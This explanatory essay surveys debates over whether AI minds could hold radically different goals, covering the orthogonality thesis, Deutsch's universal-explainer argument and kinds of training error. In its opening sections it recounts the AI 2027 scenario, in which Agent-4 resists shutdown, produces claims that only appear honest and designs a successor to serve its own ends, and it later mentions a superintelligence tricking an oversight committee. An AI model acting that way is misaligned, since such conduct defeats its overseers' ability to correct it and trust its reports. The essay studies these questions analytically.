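# Whether AI-designed minds could have goals and morals unlike ours, and what bugs in their first programming would do

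## What the question means

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether an artificial mind could have goals and moral ideas radically unlike ours, and about whether a mistake in its first programming would stay with it. The question becomes more pressing when AI systems help to design other AI systems, because the people who built the first system may have little say in what the later ones are like. In 1965, the mathematician Irving John Good reasoned that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so "could design even better machines" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

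*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional forecast that works through one chain in detail. An invented company, OpenBrain, uses hundreds of thousands of copies of a system named Agent-3 to do its research, which produces a more capable successor, Agent-4. The Agent-3 copies make some attempt to get Agent-4 to follow the Spec, OpenBrain's document on how its systems should behave. They fail because they cannot judge well enough whether they have succeeded, and because the decision-makers are unwilling to give up performance for safety. Agent-4's training mostly rewards success at hard tasks. A small part of it aims at honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions the training process cannot distinguish honest claims from those that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue doing AI research, grow in knowledge and influence, and avoid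 shutdown. It cares about human preferences about as much as most people care about the preferences of insects. According to a passage reproduced in *AI 2027 Response*, a commentary on the scenario, Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

This is a story, and its writers say there is no consensus in the literature on what goals such systems would acquire. AI already does some of the work the story describes, but it writes code for people who still decide what the next model should be like. Salvaggio reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. He also reports an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in a study Anthropic commissioned. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would earlier have risen in two, and that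 AI help with code accounts for 80% of the acceleration. METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to that figure, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement on the company's own scale.

### Minds, goals and moral ideas

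In the broad sense, a mind is any system that forms a picture of its situation and chooses its actions based on it. It need not be conscious. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses a similarly broad notion of intelligence, as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. Followers of the physicist David Deutsch use "mind" more narrowly. According to *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary that one of them posted on the forum LessWrong, a thing can create either any knowledge that it is possible to create or none. On this view, neither a dog nor the Go-playing program AlphaGo can create knowledge. *Why I No Longer Find Rationalist AI Safety Arguments* applies the same standard to language models, which on this view will not become minds however large they grow. Experiments on today's models are direct evidence about minds in the broad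 sense, but anyone who accepts the narrow sense will give them little weight.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another of the agent's goals. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) describes final goals as the ones to which an agent tailors everything else it does. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return, which people do to avoid trouble that would get in the way of the things they care about. An agent's behavior alone often doesn't show which kind of goal it is pursuing. For example, Agent-4 resists shutdown, and it might do so because it values its own survival or because it couldn't do any more research once switched off.

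Saying that a machine "wants" something need not imply that it feels anything. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. Their definition doesn't require the system to have desires or an internal representation of the goal.

A moral idea is an idea about what someone ought to do, or about what is good, cruel or fair. It ranks actions or outcomes as better or worse, which a plain statement of fact does not. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky contrasts the fact that it is sunny outside with the judgement that it is better to be outside than in. A mind can pursue a goal with no moral idea behind it, and it can also understand a moral idea thoroughly without being guided by it. *AI 2027* supposes that a language model fresh from its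 first stage of training already understands "virtuous" roughly as people do, with about as much disagreement as people have among themselves. Agent-4, the AI that goes wrong in that scenario, starts from the same stage, so its failure does not come from ignorance of human morals.

### Three senses of "radically different"

An artificial mind might have goals radically different from ours, be impossible for us to understand, or be impossible to change by argument. Writers easily move from one of these claims to another, but evidence for one may not support the others.

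A mind wants different things from us, in the sense used here, if its final goals differ from ours. Different instrumental goals are not enough, since two people who want the same thing often pursue it in different ways. Bostrom pictures a space of all the minds that could be built or could evolve, in which human minds form one small, tight cluster. Even a creature from another planet would probably care about some familiar things, such as food, injury or its offspring, because it too would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

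A mind is impossible to understand if it has ideas that no human could grasp, however much time and help they had. That is a much stronger claim than that its ideas are hard to follow at present. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 thinks in an internal code as opaque to Agent-3 as Agent-3's own code is to people, but a good enough translator might make such a code understandable. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, considers where the line falls. Deutsch holds that a shortage of speed or memory is no barrier in principle, because people can make up for it with computers, as they long have with pencil and paper. One commenter replies that a child in kindergarten could learn to carry out the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic and still have no idea why he was doing them. If that counts as failing to understand, then a large enough difference in quantity may amount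 to a difference in kind.

Saying that argument cannot change a mind means that no reasoning, however sound, would lead it to give up its final goals. Instrumental goals are easier to change, and Bostrom notes that an intelligent agent will routinely revise them when it learns something new. A sand-counter of this kind would adopt a faster way to count if it heard of one, but it would keep counting even if shown that counting sand is pointless.

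A mind can differ from ours in one of these ways without differing in the others. A sand-counter built to drop any goal it cannot defend against criticism would still have strange wants, but anyone could understand it and a good argument could change it. A medical system might want exactly what a good doctor wants and listen to every objection, yet reach its diagnoses through concepts no human could ever form. It would be alien only in that we could not understand it. A human fanatic may want ordinary things, such as honour and a safe home for his family, and be easy to understand, yet no argument will change his mind. Yudkowsky's standard example, the paperclip maximiser, combines two of the differences. It is an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can predict with great accuracy what people will say about right and wrong, but their arguments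 do not sway it, because it chooses what to do only by calculating how many paperclips will result.

### How a model comes by its goals

Today's language models get their goals through training, whereas older writing on the subject tends to picture programmers who type a goal into the machine. Bostrom, for instance, considers designers who succeed in building a system that pursues "a particular goal set by the programmers". To train a model, developers write a program that adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model does well at some task. In pretraining, the task is to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, and a model that has learned to do this can imitate many kinds of author. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with the sort of answers the developers like, or on rewards. In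 reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, the model produces its own answers or actions, a person or another program scores them, and the adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The model acquires whatever goals it has during training, as its parameters change, so its "first programming" is a mixture of training code, text, examples and scoring rules. Any of these can introduce a fault. The finished model contains no line that specifies its goals, so developers have to work them out, largely by watching what the model does.

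### Four ways to miss the designers' intention

A coding error is a mistake that stops a program from carrying out its author's stated aim. For example, a programmer might mean to add a point for each polite answer but type a minus sign, so that the training rewards rudeness. This is a bug in the everyday sense, and a colleague could find it by comparing the program with the stated aim.

That comparison would not reveal a specification error, where the code correctly expresses an aim but the aim is not what its author wanted. For example, developers who want true answers might reward answers that users rate highly, and get a model that flatters its users. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this "goal misspecification" and says it often results from under-specification, where the designers leave out something they care about.

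Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system, in new situations, pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. It can happen even when the code and the aim are both right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* illustrates it with a video game in which an agent earns a reward if and only if it collects a coin. During training, reaching the coin nearly always means reaching the end of the level too. The agent learns to head for the end of the level, and keeps doing so in later games where the coin is somewhere else.

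Shah and colleagues explain in general terms how this can happen. A model's parameters determine how it behaves, and training looks for parameter settings that score well on the training data. Two settings may both score well there but produce different behaviour in situations the data do not cover. The training score then gives little reason to choose between them, so which one the developers get depends on the learning method's built-in leanings and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values.

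One of their demonstrations uses an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. At first, its training world included a partner bot that visited the spheres in that order, so the agent could learn the order by watching. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, navigating the obstacles well but receiving repeated penalties, which it could observe. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues treat this second failure as incompetence. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the system keeps the abilities it would need for the intended goal but uses its abilities for something else.

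The two failures need different fixes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a learned model of how the world works. A better model of the world would probably make its plans less clumsy, but it wouldn't correct a wrong goal and would make the system better at achieving it.

The remaining kind of fault occurs when a model learns something from its training data that nobody meant to teach it. A company might fine-tune a model on old customer-service emails to teach it facts about the products, and find that it has also learned the staff's habit of blaming the customer. This kind of fault is hard to spot in advance because the examples may serve their intended purpose well.

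*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows that a system can have a badly specified goal and also misgeneralise it. Agent-4 seems to have both problems. Its training rewarded claims that merely appeared honest, which is a specification error. Its attachment to AI research for its own sake looks more like goal misgeneralisation, because during training that attachment coincided with doing the work its builders wanted.

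### The two positions

Bostrom and Yudkowsky are prominent defenders of the view that an artificial mind with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. It concerns which minds are possible and, as Yudkowsky stresses, not which ones people will want to build. On this view, people could build a nice AI, but they could also try and fail, and the resulting AI would not decide to be nice of its own accord.

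Deutsch holds that humans are universal explainers, minds that can create and understand any explanation that any mind can, and that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be one too. In a passage that Haggstrom (2022) quotes and disputes, he writes that humans and AIs "will never be other than equal" in every important sense. Deutsch also thinks that a general intelligence does more than carry out motives it was given. He says in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". On this view an AGI would be a person, and the summary of his talk with Clifford Siskin, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, includes the claim that trying to shackle its thinking is slavery. His allies draw on critical rationalism, the philosopher Karl Popper's view that knowledge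 grows by guessing and criticising the guesses. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* concludes that AIs would begin their lives in our culture, have the same capacity for good and evil as we do, and be no more of a threat than evil humans are now.

Deutsch's followers accept that an AI could want terrible things, as some people do. Bostrom thinks people might still predict much of what a mind with bizarre goals would do, from what its designers intended or from the instrumental goals that almost any final goal would give it. The two sides disagree most about whether a mind could follow every objection to its final goals, find no fault in the reasoning, and go on pursuing those goals exactly as before.

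## The case that a mind can have any goal, 1984 to 2013

### A space with many kinds of mind

The idea of a space of possible minds is older than the dispute about AI goals. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman (1984) objected to treating "mind" as something a thing either has or lacks. He wanted researchers to study the different abilities of animals, people and machines, and the software-like designs behind them. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote (quoted by the science writer Philip Ball, 2022). In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Murray Shanahan (2018) describes a space that includes the animals on Earth, extraterrestrials, life that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build.

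Variety among minds does not by itself show that a mind could have any goal. Termites, lambs and human toddlers differ enormously in what they can do, but natural selection shaped all of them. Sloman (2002) also proposed, in *Can We Design a Mind*, that the space of possible designs has an intelligible structure, and rejected the view that minds are tangled messes of mechanisms that happen to work. On his view, people could come to understand even a mind very unlike ours.

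### The program is the mind

In June 2008, Yudkowsky published several short posts that turned this picture into an argument about AI. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, he writes that the program is the AI. People who imagine programming an AI mistakenly picture a small servant inside the computer who reads the program and decides whether to go along with it.

He illustrates the mistake with stories from people who tutored programming students. One student's program printed a total before calculating it, so it always printed zero. The student thought the computer should have put the steps in the right order, since that order was obvious. A commenter on the post defended the student by pointing out that some programming languages do work out the order themselves, but they do so because somebody built that ability in. Similarly, an AI will look over its goals and reject a bad one only if something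 in its design leads it to.

*Are there really no ghosts in the machine?*, a 2015 reply, objects that this ignores machine learning. Programmers now write a seed program that learns from its situation and changes itself, so they no longer decide everything it will do. This describes current methods fairly, but Yudkowsky had allowed for it. He wrote that events inside the machine depend on its starting instructions and on whatever data those instructions make it respond to. His example was the chess computer Deep Blue, which found better moves than its programmers could have written down. Learning makes it harder for developers to foresee a system's goals, but it doesn't add a judge outside the system to correct those goals.

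### Counting possible minds

Yudkowsky uses a counting argument to warn against claims that begin "all minds" or "no mind". He introduced it the day before *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, where he restates it. He considers only minds that can be fully specified in a trillion bits or fewer, where a bit is a 0 or 1. A claim about all of them, such as "every mind dislikes pain", has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false, because one exception refutes it. There are just as many chances for it to be true that at least one mind has some property.

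The number comes from counting possible descriptions. There are two descriptions that are one bit long, four that are two bits long, and 2ⁿ that are n bits long. When n is a trillion, 2ⁿ has about 300 billion digits. This count treats a mind as a piece of software, an assumption Yampolskiy (2014) makes explicit in *The Universe of Minds*. He sets no limit on length and finds infinitely many minds, whereas Yudkowsky's trillion-bit limit keeps the number finite.

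Two to the trillionth power overstates the number of independent chances for the rule to fail. Most strings of a trillion bits don't describe anything that could think. Many of the rest describe near-copies, which might differ only in a single stored memory, so if one dislikes pain, the other almost certainly does too. But suppose N minds differ enough that each has an independent probability p of breaking the rule. The probability that none breaks it is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e⁻ᵖᴺ for small p. Even if only one description in a trillion trillion counted as a separate mind, N would still have about 300 billion digits, so the rule would almost certainly fail unless p were unimaginably small.

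The exception is a rule for which p is exactly zero. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This follows from what a program is, so having more programs to check doesn't make a counterexample any more likely. Likewise, the number of possible minds cannot refute a claim that follows from what a mind is. Deutsch claims that all general minds have the same reach, and he presents this as following from what a mind is, so a critic has to answer his reasons. It is harder to see how a particular final goal could follow from what a mind is, since being able to plan doesn't seem to settle what to plan for.

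The argument therefore gives good reason to expect that, for most rules about what minds want, some possible mind is an exception. It helps very little in estimating the chance that anybody will build that mind, because designers do not pick programs at random. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings of twenty letters, nearly all gibberish, but people who type mostly produce words. *Counting arguments and AI* makes a similar point about evolution, which reuses and modifies parts that already work. Hands and feet have basically the same bones in a different arrangement, and the proteins that people use to see red and green are about 96% similar. AI developers also start from designs and data that have worked before. A commenter in *Seq Rerun The Design Space of Minds in General*, a later discussion of the argument, similarly treats the AIs that humans could invent in the near term as only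 a subset of the possible ones.

Yudkowsky has since conceded that the argument is "exceptionally generic", because it applies to any property of a mind and not just to goals, but he still gives it some weight. He thinks it helps break a habit that Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* describes as imagining AIs to be a strange tribe across the river and asking about its customs. If "AI" covers every possible mind outside the human cluster, the answers to most such questions depend on the design.

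### No argument persuades every possible mind

*No Universally Compelling Arguments* applies the same reasoning to persuasion. However convincing an argument seems to us, there is probably at least one possible mind that would not accept it. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that signals its agreement with an argument when one of its transistors puts out +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical machine with a trapdoor under that transistor and a little grey man inside, who climbs out at the right moment and sets the output to −3 volts. No law of physics prevents this, however good the argument is. Yudkowsky concludes that compellingness is a property of the minds that process arguments, not of the arguments themselves.

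This applies to reasoning about facts as much as to morals. Yudkowsky imagines drawing four red balls and one white ball from a barrel and asking how likely the next ball is to be red. A mind that starts with no view about the proportion of red balls might use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of reds and two to the number of draws, and answer 5/7. Another mind could follow the laws of probability just as faithfully and answer 2/7 if, for example, it had been certain from the start that the barrel held six red balls and six white ones, since two reds and five whites would now be left. The two minds differ because they began with different assumptions, and no mind can begin with none. So the fact that some possible mind would reject a moral argument doesn't make the argument bad or morality a matter of taste. Yudkowsky himself concludes that validity, in any subject,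 cannot depend on persuading every physically possible mind.

The result is also weaker than it may sound. The claim is only that for every argument there is some mind that rejects it. It doesn't follow that one capable mind would reject every argument, or that a mind people actually build would reject the good ones. The machine with the grey man has a fault in its reasoning. If he reversed its verdict on enough arguments, it would soon be unable to do anything difficult, including pursuing its goals. A mind that reasons well about everything and still wants something terrible would be more troubling.

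### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that such a mind is possible. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom presents intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, "along which possible agents can freely vary". The points on the graph are possible agents, and they include versions of the sand-counter and the paperclip maximiser that are far more intelligent than any human.

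He thinks people resist this because they attribute human motives to nonhuman things. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky, who noticed that old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and apparently assumed that the alien would too.

Bostrom limits his thesis to "more or less" any goal because he allows for some exceptions, though none of them rules out a highly intelligent agent whose goal is to make paperclips. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent may also need a goal to be connected to its decision-making before it can be said to have that goal, and this takes processing power. And if a mind could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid, it might not remain intelligent for long.

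Bostrom's definition of intelligence matters more. It covers only skill in pursuing goals, so a mind can be highly intelligent and still have goals that a philosopher would call irrational. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, and Bostrom doesn't need to disagree, because the man could still be excellent at planning. Bostrom similarly argues that even if every fully rational agent would act on objective moral facts, a very intelligent agent might not, because it might lack something else that full rationality requires.

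One could object that this wins the argument by definition, since intelligence in the ordinary sense includes some idea of what is worth doing. Yudkowsky answers that the word makes no practical difference. If a machine can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that surround a star to collect its energy, it is just as powerful whether or not we call it intelligent. He is right about that, but a definition cannot show that such a machine is possible, because great skill at planning might require certain goals.

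Bostrom finds some support for the thesis in David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a mind could learn everything there is to know, including what is good, without acquiring a new final goal. Bostrom adds that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. The mind's existing desires might override any motive its beliefs produced, high intelligence might not bring the relevant beliefs with it, or the mind might be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs or desires. Bostrom doesn't show that any of these possibilities holds.

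*The Superintelligent Will* argues for the thesis only briefly. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, an appraisal from 2014, finds it plausible at first glance because the idea of a superintelligent paperclip maker seems logically consistent and we can imagine one. That is weak evidence, because people can also imagine a program that works out whether any other program will stop, and Turing proved that no such program can exist.

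Yudkowsky has a better argument. Suppose that aliens offered to pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. We would study whatever science was useful, remember to eat, and compare plans by how many paperclips they produced. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same questions and reach the same answers. The weak form of the thesis is that at least one possible design would produce such a mind. The strong form adds that the mind need not be twisted or inefficient, because a mind pursuing a goal faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Some goals are impossible for any mind, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

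This argument shows that the ability to pursue a goal does not depend on valuing it for its own sake. But the comparison is imperfect, because people who made paperclips for money would already have a reason to make them and would never have to ask whether paperclips were worth having. A mind with no other final goal might ask, and the argument does not settle whether it could then keep the goal without damaging its reasoning. Yudkowsky accepts that if it could not, the strong form would be false.

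### Armstrong's three steps

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to defend the thesis in stages. He was arguing against the instinctive reply that a sufficiently smart AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. In *General purpose intelligence*, a draft he posted for comment, he claimed that if humans could build human-level AI, they could build it "with any goal". By the time he published *General Purpose Intelligence* in 2013, he had narrowed this to "an extremely broad spectrum of goals".

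He starts by granting that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay efficient for long, so he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. He claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals, not that an agent could move freely from one goal to another.

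#### Agents that could exist

Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that chooses its actions to earn as much reward as possible. AIXI will pursue any goal the reward is tied to, as long as its achievement can be measured. But no computer could run AIXI, and the versions one could run need enormous resources. To get to an agent that could exist in our world, Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like agent the task of designing a smaller agent to pursue its goal. If it could succeed, the smaller agent is possible. Anyone who denies this must hold that for some goal, every such attempt would fail, even one by a highly motivated human society with a million years and vast resources.

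This is more convincing as a challenge than as a proof. The imaginary designer can succeed only if an efficient agent with that goal is possible, which is the point in dispute. AIXI also shows less than it seems to. Yudkowsky notes that AIXI-tl, a computable version, can only have goals about what comes in through its senses, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to give it the goal of creating huge diamonds in the outside world. So AIXI is good evidence that a very capable agent can pursue rewards given out by any rule, but the paid paperclip makers are better evidence about goals in the outside world.

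#### Agents that humans could build

The easiest case for Armstrong is an AI with a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, which its programmers wrote separately from its planning. They could replace the rule without changing the planning. He doesn't rely on this case, because goals and planning are not so neatly separated in neural networks and humans. He points instead to how widely motives vary among humans, who include saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. If people could copy a human brain into a computer, the copy would have the original's goals, however strange. Developers could then push those goals further, for example by rewarding the copy of a saint for increasingly saintly behaviour.

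Armstrong also proposes ways to give an AI goals beyond the human range. Many people with a gun to their head would use all their intelligence to do almost anything they were told. Armstrong suggests building the gunman and the victim into one system, in which a simple monitor measures progress towards some goal and punishes the rest of the AI when it falls short. Another method is to introduce bugs on purpose. Flipping a few bits would probably make the agent somewhat less intelligent, but it would also give it new goals. Evolution or some other process of improvement could then restore its intelligence. Armstrong expects this to undo only part of the change in its goals, though he has no experiment to support that.

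The argument from human motives is solid if people can copy brains, but it covers only the small cluster of minds we already know. The gunman design covers many more, but it raises the question of whose goal the system has. Armstrong says that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By that definition, the whole system has the monitor's goal, even though the thinking part wants only to avoid punishment. The definition is good enough for predicting what the system will do, but not for deciding whether argument could change a mind's final goals, because the thinking part never held the monitor's goal as a final goal.

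#### Agents that humans could build indirectly

Armstrong regards superhuman AI as the case where the thesis seems most vulnerable. People would probably create it through some process, such as an AI repeatedly improving itself, and that process might be unable to produce an AI with some goals. He describes two ways the thesis could fail. There might be large categories of goals that no superintelligence we designed could have, which he calls incompleteness. Or all the superintelligences we designed might end up with one of a small set of goals, which he calls convergence.

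He finds convergence very unlikely. It would have to happen even when designers knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it, and designers with immoral goals would have every reason to try. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He also questions why designers' mistakes should make AIs' goals cluster together, since accidents and faulty programming might just as well scatter them more widely. He admits that his case against incompleteness is weaker, because it is more plausible that some goals are impossible for an AI to have than that nearly all are.

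He then describes an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that does nothing except answer questions accurately. A human-level AI with some unusual goal could ask the Oracle what would happen if it took various actions, and choose the one that served its goal best. Together they would form a superintelligent system with that goal. Anyone who rejects this must hold that nobody could build an Oracle. Armstrong finds that hard to believe, because every superintelligence needs to predict the consequences of its actions, and it would be odd if only those with certain goals could do so.

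The Oracle argument works against anyone who accepts that prediction is a separable skill. Its weak point is that the human-level partner, if it has to think of the actions to ask about, may never think of the best ones. The combined system would then fall short of a true superintelligence. Armstrong also proposes a committee of human-level AIs that checks everything a superintelligence does, but he acknowledges that this fails if the superintelligence could trick any such committee. Whether builders could keep a goal intact through many rounds of improvement is also partly an empirical question.

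Armstrong says his results do not prove the thesis for agents we could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. He defends a weaker claim about those agents, that high intelligence constrains their possible final goals very little.

### Possible goals and probable goals

None of this shows which goals an AI will probably have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who warn about AI often blur the difference between what is possible and what is likely. When challenged, they defend the modest claim that high intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, but at other times they write as if they had shown a substantial chance of an unfriendly AI. The post attributes this partly to misleading language in the two papers that did most to establish the thesis.

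*Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes the claim that people could design an AI to pursue any goal from the claim that a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while running. Switching is easy if the system's model of the world, its planner and its rule for scoring results are separate, because one can change the rule and keep the rest. Many trained systems aren't divided this way. They learn directly which actions earn reward, so they don't have to work out a new plan each time, but what they learn may be of little use for a different goal. The post disputes only the claim about switching, so it does not contradict Bostrom. But it suggests that practical methods will often produce abilities and goals together, so the choice of method affects which combinations occur.

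A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* applies this to foundation models, which include today's large language models. The commenter thinks these models have a limited kind of orthogonality, in that they are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training data, roughly any goal a human might have. The commenter guesses that some of this flexibility remains after reinforcement learning. If so, such a model is unlikely to have counting sand as its final goal, but it could still have the goals of a tyrant or a swindler.

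Defenders can reply that the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. Yudkowsky says that it requires only that at least one possible agent could have each goal, and that a particular architecture may suit some goals much better than others. Its purpose is to refute the view that any sufficiently intelligent AI must turn out kind, or must turn out selfish. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, whether an arbitrary one or one that respects humans. Armstrong expects designers to aim for a narrow range of goals, and says the thesis is mainly a warning to them that intelligence alone will not guarantee good ones.

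This reply is sound, but it means that anyone who predicts disaster needs a further premise about how people build AI. Bostrom's is that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, than one with human-like values. That is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal down, since a paperclip is much easier to define than kindness. It is less obvious for a model that begins by learning to imitate human writing. Even then, developers might miss their target. The harm would depend on how far they missed and on how wide a range of goals people could live with, and the size of the space of possible minds doesn't settle either.

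If the thesis were false, that would not necessarily be good news. According to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that only certain goals can remain stable in powerful AI systems that reflect on themselves, though he does not consider this the most likely outcome. The unstable goals might include the ones friendly to humans.

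## Deutsch's argument that all general minds have the same reach, 2011 to 2016

Even if an artificial mind could have almost any goal, people might still be able to understand it. The main argument for this comes from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Deutsch accepts that minds can hold very different ideas, but he argues that any mind that can create explanations could, with enough time and memory, create every explanation that any other mind can. If he is right, no artificial mind could be as far beyond us in understanding as we are beyond chickens.

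### The argument and what supports it

The argument has five steps:

1. Computation is universal. A general-purpose computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, and the human brain is a computer of this kind.
2. Creating an explanation is a computation. Knowledge is a form of information, and physical objects can process information in only one basic way, the one Turing described.
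3. Humans are already universal explainers.
4. An artificial mind can therefore differ from a human one only in what it knows, how fast it thinks and how much it can remember.
5. People can add speed and memory to their own brains, because the technology that makes artificial minds faster could make human ones faster too.

Deutsch concludes that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such". He expects machines to speed up human thinking and take over its drudgery, but not to introduce a new kind of thinking. A reader quotes the whole passage in the comments on Häggström's *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022).

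The claim that computation is universal rests partly on Turing's 1936 proof that a single machine could carry out any calculation that any other machine of its type could. The proof is about abstract machines with unlimited memory, so applying it to brains requires the further claim that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls this the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle in his interview *David Deutsch*. No known physical process violates it, but Deutsch told Patel that nobody can prove a computer could simulate a human brain until somebody does it or has a design that provably works.

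If the principle holds, creating an explanation must be a computation, because brains do it and brains are physical objects. But understanding something may take more than computing it. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that with unlimited paper and time he could probably compute A(5,5), a value of the Ackermann function. The answer has far more digits than there are atoms in the visible universe. He could follow every rule correctly and still be unable to relate the result to anything else he knows.

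The claim that humans are universal explainers is a conjecture, and Deutsch's own view of animals shows that it doesn't follow from Turing's theorem. In the podcast conversation *Surviving the Cosmos*, the writer Sam Harris (2016) asked him whether a superintelligent alien trying to teach us everything there is to know might get no further than a person teaching quantum computing to a chicken. Deutsch answered that a chicken's neurons are about as fast as ours, but that it has too little memory and doesn't know how to learn a language. He guessed that a chimpanzee has enough memory, but that the only way to give it the missing knowledge would be surgery on a minute scale, which he thinks would be very immoral. So on his account a chimpanzee's brain could run a human mind, but no chimpanzee understands quantum computing because its brain lacks the right program. Turing's theorem doesn't establish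 whether our own program can reach every explanation.

Another comment in the same LessWrong discussion suggests that something built into people, such as an innate structure for language, might permanently rule out some ideas, because people can't wipe their brains and load new contents. Similarly, a cash register may contain a general-purpose processor, but a shopkeeper can't turn it into a word processor by pressing its keys.

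The astronomer Martin Rees thinks that extraterrestrials might understand things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that if a special part of their brains made this possible, that part could only be another computer, which sends signals to the rest of the brain and changes the levels of certain chemicals. He argues that an artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job in a human brain. This is a good reply to the claim that some ideas must stay out of our reach forever, but it shows only that people could acquire the missing ability, whereas Deutsch claims that they already have it.

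He also argues that nobody has a good explanation of why such a limit should exist. Mathematicians had to prove that programs cannot settle some questions, such as Turing's question of which programs stop. Even if the laws of physics contained a function that no computer could evaluate, Deutsch says, we could still write it down and understand its properties. The lack of an explanation is only weak evidence that there is no limit, though it is fair to ask for one. As a commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out, we shouldn't expect to have examples of things humans can't think of, because no human could think of them.

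If humans are universal explainers, then an artificial mind can differ from us only in knowledge, speed and memory. Whether people could make up the difference is partly an engineering question. Deutsch told Harris that if an alien's idea took a terabyte to store and a human brain held only 100 gigabytes, we could enlarge our brains without breaking any law of physics. A LessWrong commenter agrees that his future self could come to understand anything if someone slowly added hardware to his brain until it felt like part of him, but he doubts that this future self could explain it all to him as he is now. So the argument is stronger as a claim about what people could become than about what they can understand today.

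### The 2011 exchange on LessWrong

In 2011, LessWrong readers argued about these ideas in the comments on *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a post about a talk Deutsch had given in Oxford. His main defender there was Elliot Temple, who uses the name curi. This identification is fairly secure, because curi linked to a letter on the website curi.us in *Open Letter to MIRI + Tons of Interesting Discussion* in 2017, and a commenter on Häggström's blog attributes posts on that site to Temple. Deutsch's book thanks Temple for reading earlier drafts.

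Temple argued that AGIs would not improve themselves at a runaway pace. The first ones would already be universal, so there would be little in their design to improve except speed. They would have to get better by learning more, through the same process as humans.

One critic, who also thought runaway improvement unlikely, replied that speed matters a great deal. He imagined an AI that proved P = NP, which would mean, roughly, that a computer can quickly find answers to any problem whose answers it can quickly check. Most experts think this is false. But if the AI also found a practical method, it could break into most of the world's servers and work out how proteins fold, which would help it engineer a virus. Temple answered that a human could find the same proof and that an AGI would have no special advantage in looking for it.

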